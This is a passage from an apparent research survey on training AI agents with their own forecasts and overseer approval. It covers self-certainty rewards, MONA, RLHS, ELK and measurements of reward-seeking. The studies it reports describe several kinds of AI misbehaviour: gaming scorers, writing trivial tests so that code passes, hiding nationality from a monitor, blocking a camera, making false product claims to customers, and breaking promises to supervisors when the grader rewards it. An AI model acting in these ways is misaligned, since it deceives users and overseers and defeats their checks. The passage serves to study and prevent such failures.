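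The agent also earns a reward if the keywords in its forecast appear in the later text. This reward is easier to earn without foresight. One training example for a search task lists "agent, target, biographical, fact, search", and a word like "search" is likely to appear whatever the agent finds. The agent also writes part of the later text, so it can include the keywords itself.

The stated confidence then becomes a reward for the policy. The training code reinforces the reasoning and actions in each attempt according to

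advantage from the real outcome + ω · advantage from the stated confidence

where ω is 0.2 for search and 0.1 for math. This could encourage flattering predictions, because a higher forecast now earns more. Two features work against it. The second advantage applies only to the words after the forecast, while the forecast itself learns from the calibration and keyword rewards. The calibration reward should also correct forecasts that become too high. But the policy and the predictor share all their weights, so the separation is incomplete.

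The confidence reward can also have a larger effect than one would expect from ω. For search, the code compares the confidence stated in each attempt with that in four other attempts at the same question, then divides the difference by their spread. If four attempts state 90% and the fifth states 91%, the fifth gets the same boost as if the others had stated 10%. If all five attempts fail in the same way, their real outcomes don't distinguish them, so training reinforces actions based on stated confidence alone.

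On seven sets of search questions, the full method averaged 50.6%, against 49.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting model. Raising ω to 0.5 lowered the average to 49.2%, and removing the keyword reward lowered it to 50.1%. These differences are small, and none of the ablations removes only the calibration term, so the results do not show whether that term kept the forecasts honest.

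Zhang and colleagues give examples as evidence of better calibration. In one, the question was who threw the overalls in Mistress Murphy's chowder. A model without their preliminary training in foresight wrote a vague plan and stated 100% confidence, while a model with that training wrote a more specific plan and stated 90%. But the question comes from an old comic song, and the second model mistook it for one about a television show. Better evidence would compare stated confidence with actual success over many questions.

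### A separate predictor, checked against real outcomes

In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the predictor separate from the policy. Their method, WM-PPO, builds the policy, world model and critic on one frozen language model but gives each its own adapter, a small set of trainable parameters added to the frozen network. The world model learns only from observations that actually followed the agent's actions, not from reward.

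At each step, the policy proposes four actions and carries out the first. The world model predicts the outcome of each distinct action, and the critic estimates the chance of success from the predicted outcome. Training then makes the policy more likely to choose the action with the highest estimate. This still allows plan selection, because the highest estimate may be wrong.

To catch such mistakes, the agent replays some attempts up to a random step, tries a different action, and continues to the end. The training code records how often the estimates favored the action that did better. If a group of comparisons has not recently predicted real results, the code gives that group no weight. The critic also learns from the average of the four estimates rather than the highest, which avoids the optimizer's curse at that point.

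The table shows success rates in percent. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method, and here it used a similar number of real steps.

| Version | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5 | 39.3 |
| PPO with the extra branches but no predicted comparisons | 78.5 | 40.8 |
| Comparisons from a world model that stops learning | 76.3 | 38.7 |
| Comparisons from an updated world model | 88.4 | 47.2 |
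| The same, with the extra target for the critic | 87.5 | 52.9 |

The extra branches accounted for much of the gain on ALFWorld, but most of the gain on ScienceWorld came from the predictions. Using a frozen world model worked no better than making no comparisons, though Gao and colleagues ran that version only once. Late in ScienceWorld training, the frozen model's strongest preferences matched the real outcomes 53–64% of the time, compared with 88–93% for an updated model. As with the robot simulators, a fixed model became less reliable as the policy changed.

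Removing the check on real outcomes also hurt performance. On ScienceWorld, an agent that gave every comparison full weight improved fastest at first but later improved no faster than PPO, because most of its smaller preferences were close to guesses.

Accurate predictions made more difference here than in the audit, probably because the agent used them directly to choose actions. In a preliminary test on ALFWorld, the agent succeeded 56.9% of the time when it took the most common of its four proposed actions. Choosing by predicted consequences raised this to 61.7% with an untrained world model and 66.4% with a trained one. Choosing by the real consequences raised it to 70.4%.

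A world model can be accurate on average but fail on particular kinds of observations. In their survey of text-based world models, Li and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 99% for single-step predictions in games like these. Gao and colleagues' model exactly predicted 99.7% of the observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects, which an agent needs to predict when it is searching for a hidden object.

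The critic can also rank actions correctly while misjudging their chances of success. In one ScienceWorld task, the agent must select a non-living thing and move it into a box. Critics from three training runs all correctly ranked going into the hallway above selecting air, which can't be put in a box, but they overestimated the agent's chances after it selected air. They estimated a 3–34% chance of success, and none of 24 attempts succeeded. After the agent went into the hallway instead, they estimated a 54–80% chance, and 19 of 24 attempts succeeded.

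### Agreement among the model's own answers

A model can also train without any outside check on its answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a method in which the model answers each question several times and receives a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. The most common answer is often more accurate than a single attempt, so it can substitute for the correct answer.

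Suppose a model answers ten questions. On seven, it gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other three, it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 30%. Its average accuracy is 51%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 70%. But the model is now completely certain of three wrong answers, and asking it again will never produce the right ones.

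*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward pushes the probability of the most likely answer toward 1, even if that answer is wrong. The gain in the example comes from using knowledge the model already had. Once the model always gives its most common answer, further training of this kind can't improve its answers to those questions.

Further training can also make the model worse. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), models trained on majority votes can improve at first and then collapse as they learn to exploit their own labels. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example from a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. By step 846, the model was answering 0 to unrelated questions and earning the full reward because all its answers agreed. When asked how much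 sugar to dissolve in water, it could still work out the correct answer of 68.4 grams in its reasoning, but the reward had trained it to give 0 as the final answer.

Training an agent to agree with itself can hurt its performance even when it also receives a real reward. Gao and colleagues added majority-vote labels for actions to PPO, and the agent's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 27.0% to 17.2%, while PPO alone reached 63.5%. On ScienceWorld, the success rate was 25.0% with the labels and 39.3% without them. In an earlier test, a single round of training on such labels alone had made almost no difference, so the damage seems to accumulate over repeated rounds.

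### Confidence as the only reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded confidence directly. Their method, Intuitor, uses a score called self-certainty. Each time the model writes a token (a word or part of one), it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal, averaged over the whole answer:

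average of KL(U‖p)

where p is the model's distribution over the next token and U gives every token the same probability. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, the score would be 0.51 when the model gave one of them 90%, and 1.61 when it gave that token 99%. It makes no difference whether the token is right.

After ten training steps on a set of math problems, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on this score solved 61.8% of the test problems, compared with 59.6% for a model trained on the correct answers. By the end, the model trained on correct answers was ahead, with 63.6% to Intuitor's 61.2%, and both were well above the original model's 54.4%. A version trained on majority votes also reached 63.6%. On a programming test that none of them had trained for, Intuitor scored 15.3%, compared with 8.5% for the model trained on correct answers.

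The result depended on which copy of the model supplied the score. When a fixed copy of the original model supplied it, the policy learned within about 100 steps to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised the average certainty, but accuracy collapsed. The policy had exploited the fixed scorer much as the robot policies exploited their simulators. Training remained stable when the current model supplied the score. Using the current model is not a general solution, however, because majority-vote labels also come from the current model.

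How the score was used in training also mattered. Intuitor treats the score as a fixed number and reinforces answers that score above average. When Zhao and colleagues instead adjusted the model's parameters directly to increase the score, performance collapsed. This is close to an experimental test of the stop-gradient, because the direct method lets the model raise its score by sharpening its probabilities without finding a better answer. Random rewards also caused a collapse in these experiments, so the benefit of coin-flip rewards in the ALFWorld audit does not extend to all training.

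Zhao and colleagues found that Intuitor increased the model's confidence overall and widened the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. The wider gap makes confidence more useful for choosing among answers, but does not show that the model is well calibrated. For example, a model that assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one separates them perfectly but is still badly overconfident about the wrong ones.

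Later methods try to catch a wrong majority early. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes TTRL-Guard, which intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, and Co-Rewarding, which also looks for agreement across related questions. These safeguards make a model less likely to reinforce its own mistakes, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

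Rewarding a model for accurately stating its chance of success affects its confidence differently than majority voting does. Suppose a model's most common answer to a question has a 60% chance of being right. Under majority voting, the model earns the most by always giving that answer, which removes any sign of doubt. Under Zhang and colleagues' calibration reward, it earns 0.36 on average if it states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%. But this reward requires the correct answer, and self-agreement is attractive mainly for questions where nobody has supplied one.

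## Experiments in which an overseer judges predicted outcomes

When nobody has a correct answer to check against, a developer can ask an overseer to judge an agent's work. The overseer may be a person or a model standing in for one, and often has to judge a plan before anyone knows its consequences, so the score depends on what the overseer expects to happen. The agent can raise the score by proposing a better plan or by making the overseer more optimistic about the same plan. The second method is judge influence.

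### Acting on an overseer's expectations

*Approval directed agents*, a 2014 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano hosted on Arbital, proposes an alternative to agents that plan toward a goal. Before each action, the agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each option if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the option with the highest expected rating. Christiano noted that such an agent isn't optimal, because some actions have good consequences that the overseer can't anticipate.

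The agent also inherits the overseer's mistakes. In the two-plan example, an overseer who puts the chance of the large payoff at 0.3 instead of the correct 0.1 will rate the risky plan at 3.7, above the safe plan's 3. An approval-directed agent then takes the risky plan, even if its own world model has the right probability. If the agent trains on these ratings, it also gains by persuading an accurate overseer that the chance is 0.3.

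A predicted scene can mislead an overseer even when the prediction is accurate. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its world model predicts what the security camera would record after each possible plan, and a person picks the plan whose video looks best. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The model would then correctly predict a video that appears to show the diamond. It may still represent the theft, because it must track the thief to predict the video.

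Training the model to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault, may not fix the problem, because people can grade the answers only in cases they understand. In those cases, a model that reports its own belief gives the same answers as a model that reports what a person would conclude from the video. Both get the same grades, so training may produce the second kind, which would call the diamond safe after the theft. The reward function in the earlier sticker example avoided this failure as long as it correctly decoded the world model's belief about the diamonds, but a person watching a predicted video can't access that belief.

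### One-step training with an approval term

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned approval into a training method meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something the developer would not want. The paper focused on hacks that take several steps, such as blocking a sensor now to collect an undeserved reward later.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action that maximizes

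r(s,a) + E[V(s′)]

where V(s′) is the expected total of all later rewards. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, maximizes

r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without observing what the action leads to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only those whose individual steps look useful to the overseer.

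Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has control incentives over the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the approval, but not over anything later. An agent has a control incentive over something if controlling that thing could raise the agent's score. On a diagram of causes and effects, this requires a chain of arrows from the action, through that thing, to a reward the agent is trying to maximize. Ordinary reinforcement learning creates such chains through every later state and reward.

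The incentive to control the approval remains a problem because the agent can gain by making the overseer expect a better result than the action will bring. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an agent could explain its action before the overseer rates it, but they warn that this makes one-step hacks more likely. The explanation would contain a forecast, and a persuasive forecast would raise the agent's reward.

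The theorem also covers only the incentives that training creates. An agent might still find a multi-step hack by chance, or pursue one because of a character it acquired some other way.

A MONA agent's performance depends on the overseer's foresight. If the overseer's approval of an action equals the return an expert would earn after it, the agent does at least as well as the expert, and is optimal if the expert is. Real overseers fall short of this. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, which top players first thought was a blunder. MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance.

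### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in two tasks for language models and one small grid world. In the language tasks, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether rewards from the second step also trained the first.

In the programming task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Writing easy tests therefore did not lower the agent's rating, and it made it easier to write code that passed.

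Suppose an agent earns 0.1 in the first step whether it writes trivial or thorough tests, and its code then earns 1.0 on the trivial tests or 0.7 on the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with 1.1 for trivial tests and 0.8 for thorough ones, so it reinforces writing trivial tests. MONA credits the first step with 0.1 in both cases, so it reinforces neither choice over the other.

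After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically repeated one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code to sort the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent scored higher on its own tests but lower on a separate set of high-quality tests.

In the loan task, the agent rewrote a made-up loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality. It then read only the rewritten version and accepted or rejected the application. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality in the rewrite. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the rewarded decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their finances only 70% of the time. Each decision earned 1 or −1, so an agent that relied on finances could average at most 0.7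 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 with almost no penalties from the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the agent's performance dropped sharply, so its summaries must have carried nationality in a form that the monitor missed. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

In the grid world, an agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps, so the penalties totaled at most 0.5, and pushing in two boxes always earned more than pushing in one. Agents trained to look many steps ahead learned to block the camera. With accurate approval, agents trained to look only one step ahead pushed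 in a single box, as intended.

Farquhar and colleagues then added random noise to the approval. With very noisy approval, the one-step agent often failed at the task, but agents with a somewhat longer horizon still performed well without hacking. They also used MONA to train an agent that already blocked the camera every time, and it stopped doing so. This suggests that MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

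### When approval depends on outcomes

The overseer in these tests judged how an action looked. It might seem better to judge what the action leads to, as long as the agent being trained can't take part in the later steps. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. They gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the loan decision, and used the result as approval for the summary.

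The hacking came back when the agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to use nationality without any explicit mention of it. Freezing the copy did not prevent this, because the agent could still change the copy's decisions by changing what the copy read. A policy exploited a fixed scorer in much the same way in the confidence experiments described earlier.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences. In the safest of the approval methods they rank, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves actions that would help. At the other extreme, the overseer carries out the whole plan in the real world and rewards the result, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

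Handing the judgement to better forecasters falls between these extremes. An overseer could set up a prediction market in which traders bet on how much reward the agent will get. In the loan task, the traders might notice that a summary reveals the nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve a summary that breaks the rules, because the traders were betting on the reward and not on whether the agent earned it properly.

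### Feedback from simulated hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue for the opposite in *RLHS*. They studied chatbots that advise people on what to buy, and their concern was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually trains a chatbot on ratings that people give right after a conversation. The customer has not yet used the product by then, so the rating depends on the customer's prediction, which the chatbot has just influenced.

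Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways to value a conversation:

foresight value = E[U], with the state of the world drawn from the person's beliefs

hindsight value = E[U], with the state of the world drawn from a world model

U is the person's total utility from the decisions that follow the conversation. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) simulates the person's decision and its outcome, and shows both to the evaluator before asking for a rating.

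Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Of the three available, the cheapest has a 20% chance of having it and the other two don't. Buying a suitable television is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot is honest, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. If the chatbot instead makes the customer 95% sure that the cheapest television has 8K, the foresight value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so immediate feedback rewards the false claim. The hindsight value of the same purchase is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so hindsight feedback rewards honesty.

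This works even if the world model is inaccurate, as long as its predictions don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. If the model puts the chance of 8K at 40%, the purchase is worth −0.2, and honesty still scores higher. But if the simulator's prompt includes the conversation and its output treats the false claim as true, the purchase is worth 0.90 again. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt. The chatbot's words can then affect what the customer buys, but not whether the product turns out to be suitable.

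Liang and colleagues argue that under this condition, the outcomes can come from the AI's own world model, because the AI has no incentive to distort them. However, independence doesn't prevent the AI from learning to recommend products that the simulator happens to overrate. For example, if the simulator put the chance of 8K above 50%, it would reward the false claim.

Liang and colleagues also show how much a simulation can miss by stopping early. With a discount factor γ and N simulated steps, the consequences it leaves out can change the comparison between two policies by at most

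γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 with no simulated steps, 1.09 with 20 and 0.05 with 50. The limit doesn't include errors in the simulation.

### The marketplace experiments

The main experiments used an imaginary shop. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, while the customer had one requirement and had to ask about it. The chatbot's information sometimes left a feature unspecified. A customer who bought a suitable product earned a utility equal to the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Buying an unsuitable product was worth −1, and buying nothing 0.

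A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the customers and simulated the outcomes. It compared conversations with two shops and chose the more satisfactory one, either right after the conversations or after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. Liang and colleagues used these choices to train a 7-billion-parameter chatbot. The table shows results from two standard training methods, PPO and DPO, with satisfaction rated from −1 to 1.

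| Method | Feedback | Source of simulated outcomes | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | None | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Hindsight | Chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | None | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 70-billion-parameter model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Under PPO with immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but would have been much better off buying nothing. Only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought a product that did not meet their requirement. In one conversation, this chatbot told a customer that two televisions were 8K when neither was. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the options had 8K resolution.

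Using the chatbot's own, weaker model as the simulator reduced the benefit only slightly. This supports the claim that an imperfect simulator can help, at least in a task with one purchase and one requirement to check.

Liang and colleagues then tested 8-billion-parameter chatbots on 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained with immediate feedback, and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

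| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings given before the outcome were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have missed the difference. The simulated customers were a reasonable substitute for people in this task. In a separate test, their preferred shop matched the majority choice of 30 people in all ten scenarios.

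Hindsight made false claims less attractive but did not ensure that the chatbot gave complete advice. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, and the chatbot mentioned only the expensive one. The customer bought it, and the simulation confirmed that it had adjustable racks. The utility of the purchase was only 770/950, or 0.81, but the customer had no way to discover the cheaper option. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that showed the evaluator full information about every product, which aligned satisfaction with utility more closely.

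### Do the results conflict?

Although Farquhar and colleagues distrust feedback that depends on outcomes and Liang and colleagues distrust feedback that depends on expectations, their experiments are similar. In both the marketplace and the loan task with the frozen copy, the agent writes a text, another model reads it and makes a decision, and the result of that decision determines the score.

The marketplace and loan tasks differ in what the score measures. In the marketplace, utility reflects what the customer wanted, and the chatbot can't change whether a television has 8K resolution, so misleading advice tends to lower the score. In the loan task, the score rewards decisions that match nationality, which the developers did not want. Judging by outcomes therefore gives the agent a reason to pass on information it was supposed to remove. Hindsight simulation would probably have encouraged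 the same hack.

MONA would not have solved the marketplace problem either if the approval had come from customers' immediate ratings. A false claim about a television is a one-step hack, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent those. They describe hindsight feedback as a remedy for one-step hacks that leaves multi-step hacks possible. MONA addresses multi-step hacks, so the results don't conflict.

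The disagreement is about future systems. Farquhar and colleagues think it will be safer to use foresight feedback and prevent one-step hacks in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools. They expect very capable agents to find long strategies that score well for reasons nobody understands. Liang and colleagues expect hindsight feedback to improve as world models become more accurate. Neither experiment can settle this, because the agents were small or are now old and, except in the grid world, the tasks involved only one or two decisions.

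An overseer in the marketplace who could see the product information would catch a false claim about resolution before anyone bought anything. Checking an agent's factual claims doesn't require rewarding the agent for what happens later, so a developer could combine this check with MONA.

### Labeling imagined behavior

In older work, people judged imagined behavior for a different reason, to avoid dangerous trials. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, which fits a world model to recorded experience and uses it to construct imagined trajectories. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A reward model learns from the labels, and an agent then plans with both models.

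ReQueST constructs each trajectory τ to maximize

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

J measures how informative a label would be, and p is the probability that the world model gives to the trajectory. The weight λ sets how strongly ReQueST favors realistic trajectories. Suppose a strange trajectory has a J of 3 and a probability of 0.0001, while a familiar one has a J of 1 and a probability of 0.1. ReQueST shows the strange one if λ is below 0.29 and the familiar one if λ is higher.

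The method uses four versions of J, which favor trajectories where several reward models disagree, where the predicted reward is very high, where it is very low, or where the behavior is unlike anything labeled before. The search for high predicted rewards deliberately uses plan selection to find behavior that the reward model may overrate and show it to a person before any agent acts on it.

Reddy and colleagues tested this with simulated users who labeled steps according to a known reward function. In a navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a map and was finally tested from the opposite corner, near a trap. Early in training, the reward model wrongly predicted that going beyond the goal was good. ReQueST then constructed imagined positions there, and the simulated user labeled them neutral. The finished reward model correctly identified every unsafe position, and the agent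 never fell into the trap. Agents whose labels came only from behavior in the training corner fell into it 75% of the time.

If λ is too low, the imagined scenes may be impossible to interpret or may never occur in reality. In a racing game, some trajectories built without the realism term led to the blank area beyond the edge of the map. Reddy and colleagues got the best results in this game by requiring every step to follow from the world model's predictions. If λ is too high, the person sees only familiar scenes and can't correct mistakes about unfamiliar ones. In the navigation task, the agent could learn about the trap only if ReQueST could generate positions far from the training corner. For recognizing handwritten digits, an intermediate λ worked best.

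The realism term has another weakness because p is the world model's own estimate. If the model is confidently wrong, as some robot simulators were about failed movements, a false scene can have a high p. A person will then label an imagined success as good, which is correct for the scene but not for what the movement would actually do.

Reddy and colleagues trained their world model for the racing game on random behavior, which could be dangerous outside a simulation. In 2022, Matthew Rahtz and co-authors instead trained one on safe demonstrations by people and used feedback from real people. Their agent collected objects in a three-dimensional world and behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

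### Does training make models side with the grader?

All these methods try to control what an overseer rewards. A model might also learn a more general habit of working out what its grader rewards and providing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that aims to do what its developers intended behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

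Their test changes what a model believes about the grader. The researchers train two copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one way of writing a piece of Python code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If f is one of the two styles, the grader gap is

rate of f when the grader prefers f and users don't − rate of f when users prefer f and the grader doesn't

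A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference over the users'. The documents have to put these preferences in conflict because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. Højmark and colleagues also tested conflicts with OpenAI's leadership and with an invented European law.

The test covered four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that did not include safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more at later stages. Its choices between the other parties changed much less, so it had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general. The trend was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

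*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the paper that accompanies the post, reports a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

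| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was more honest than the early one if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest if it believed the opposite. A developer who tested it only under the first belief would have concluded that training had improved its honesty. In a second test, which pressured the models to falsify reports to regulators, the late model's honesty also depended much more on this belief than the early model's did.

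Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known tendencies. They trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The test usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to exploit their graders. For one of these, based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another, based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

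None of these tests asked the models for forecasts, but they suggest that a reward-seeking model's forecasts would depend on what it believed the grader rewarded. If it believed that the grader compared forecasts with real outcomes, it would have a reason to be accurate. If it believed that the grader preferred confident plans, it would have a reason to overstate its plans' chances of success, and if it believed that the grader was cautious, it would have a reason to understate them.

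This would also make a stop-gradient less effective. A developer can keep the score for a plan from training the words of the forecast, but a model may learn from other tasks to please graders and apply that habit when it writes a forecast. A developer could check for this with the contrastive method by training one copy of a model on documents in which graders prefer optimistic forecasts and users prefer cautious ones, reversing the preferences for the other copy, and having both estimate the chance that the same plans will succeed. If the first copy gives 80% and the second gives 50%, at least one of the estimates reflects something other than the evidence about the plans.

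## Observations of forecasts in medicine, online platforms, organisations and human thinking

Some of the biases seen in agents trained on their own predictions also appear in hospitals, search engines, company budgets and everyday thinking. This evidence is less controlled than the experiments with trained agents, but it shows what happens when real decisions depend on a forecast.

### A prognosis that makes itself true

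Doctors often choose a treatment partly based on a statistical model's prediction of how the patient will fare. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model used this way can harm patients and still pass a standard accuracy check.

In their example, a medical center gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. Researchers fit a model to past records, and it correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so the center stops treating them. But radiotherapy would have helped these patients, because fast-growing tumors respond better to it, and the center now treats only patients who don't benefit.

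Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumors and half have fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumors, 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumors, 40% survive that long with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The new policy of withholding radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumors then lowers overall six-month survival from 50% to 40%.

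A common accuracy check is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model had given worse forecasts to patients with fast-growing tumors, and more of those patients now die, so the forecasts better separate survivors from patients who die.

A calibration check would show that something had changed, because the model gave these patients a 40% chance of survival and only 20% survived, but it would not show whether the change was good or bad. In a simple setting with two groups of patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past records stays calibrated in use only if it changes no treatment, or changes treatment only where doing so does not affect outcomes. If the center refits the model to its new records, the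 forecast becomes 20%, which is correct again and is now a fixed point. The new records contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumors, so they cannot show what was lost by withholding treatment.

A hospital can also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that is working because its measured accuracy has fallen. Suppose a model divides people equally into a group with a 30% risk of a heart attack and a group with a 10% risk, and doctors give the first group a drug that halves its risk. The AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer.

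The extreme case is withdrawing care from patients forecast to die. If doctors end life support for everyone with a forecast chance of survival below 5%, nearly all of those patients will die, and no one can tell from the records whether their chance with continued care was 3% or 30%. In a milder version already in use, doctors rely on a prognostic score for small cell lung cancer to avoid aggressive treatment of patients with a poor outlook, because they expect it to be futile.

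The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, though its medical assumptions are realistic. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. Such harm could therefore easily occur, but the simulations don't measure how often it does. The researchers argue that the best test is to give the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

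Here the forecast both influences the outcome and affects which data are collected, even if pessimistic forecasts aren't rewarded. An agent that drops every task it expects to fail has the same problem.

### How far a ranking moves its readers

A search engine's ranking is an implicit forecast of which result people will want. If people click on a result because it comes first, the ranking produces some of the clicks that seem to confirm it. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this effect in *An engine not a camera*.

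They were estimating performative power, which is how much a platform can change people's behavior by changing what its algorithm does. The definition comes from the theory of performative prediction, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the measured effect of any one change is a lower bound on performative power.

The researchers asked 85 people to install a browser extension and collected data from September 2023 to January 2024. For each search, the extension chose at random whether to leave the page alone or rearrange it, for example by swapping the first two results or hiding the advertisements. It did this before the page became visible, causing a delay of about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. It recorded the position of each click but not the search itself. The cleaned data contained 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

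Google's top result normally received 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it received 24%, a loss of 44% of its traffic. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. The second result lost 39% of its clicks when it dropped to third. The effect was largest on searches where Google shows a box of shopping offers. A one-place drop combined with advertisements and a shopping box reduced the top result's clicks by 66%, although such searches made up only 3.2% of the data.

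In every arrangement, the result in first place received the most clicks on average. A system retrained on those clicks would tend to keep whichever of these rankings it started with, so all of them are close to performatively stable. Relevance still mattered, since Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there. A developer could use random swaps like these to estimate how many clicks come from position alone, and correct the training data for that effect.

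The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the sample may not be typical. The changes also had to be mild, because people who get bad results may start to search differently. An experiment on Bing in the European Commission's antitrust case against Google ended after a week for this reason. However, the Commission's decision against Google for favoring its own shopping service offers some confirmation, because it reported a similar loss of clicks in the United Kingdom after a two-place drop.

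These numbers measure the opportunity for outcome influence, or how much a system could gain by steering clicks. They don't show that training led Google's ranking to steer them. Any trained agent that presents options to people probably has this opportunity, though the effect could be much larger or smaller for an assistant that gives a single answer.

### Forecasts that set a target or win approval

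People who make forecasts at work often know how their superiors will use the forecasts. If a forecast will become a target, they have an incentive to forecast low.

Soviet enterprises received bonuses for meeting or beating a target, so their managers tried to convince the planners that output would be small. Suppose a manager knows the enterprise can produce 120 units, and the bonus is 1,000 rubles plus 7 for each unit above the target. The bonus is 1,000 rubles if the target is 120, but 1,140 if the manager persuades the planners that 100 is realistic. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) analyzes an attempt to fix this problem.

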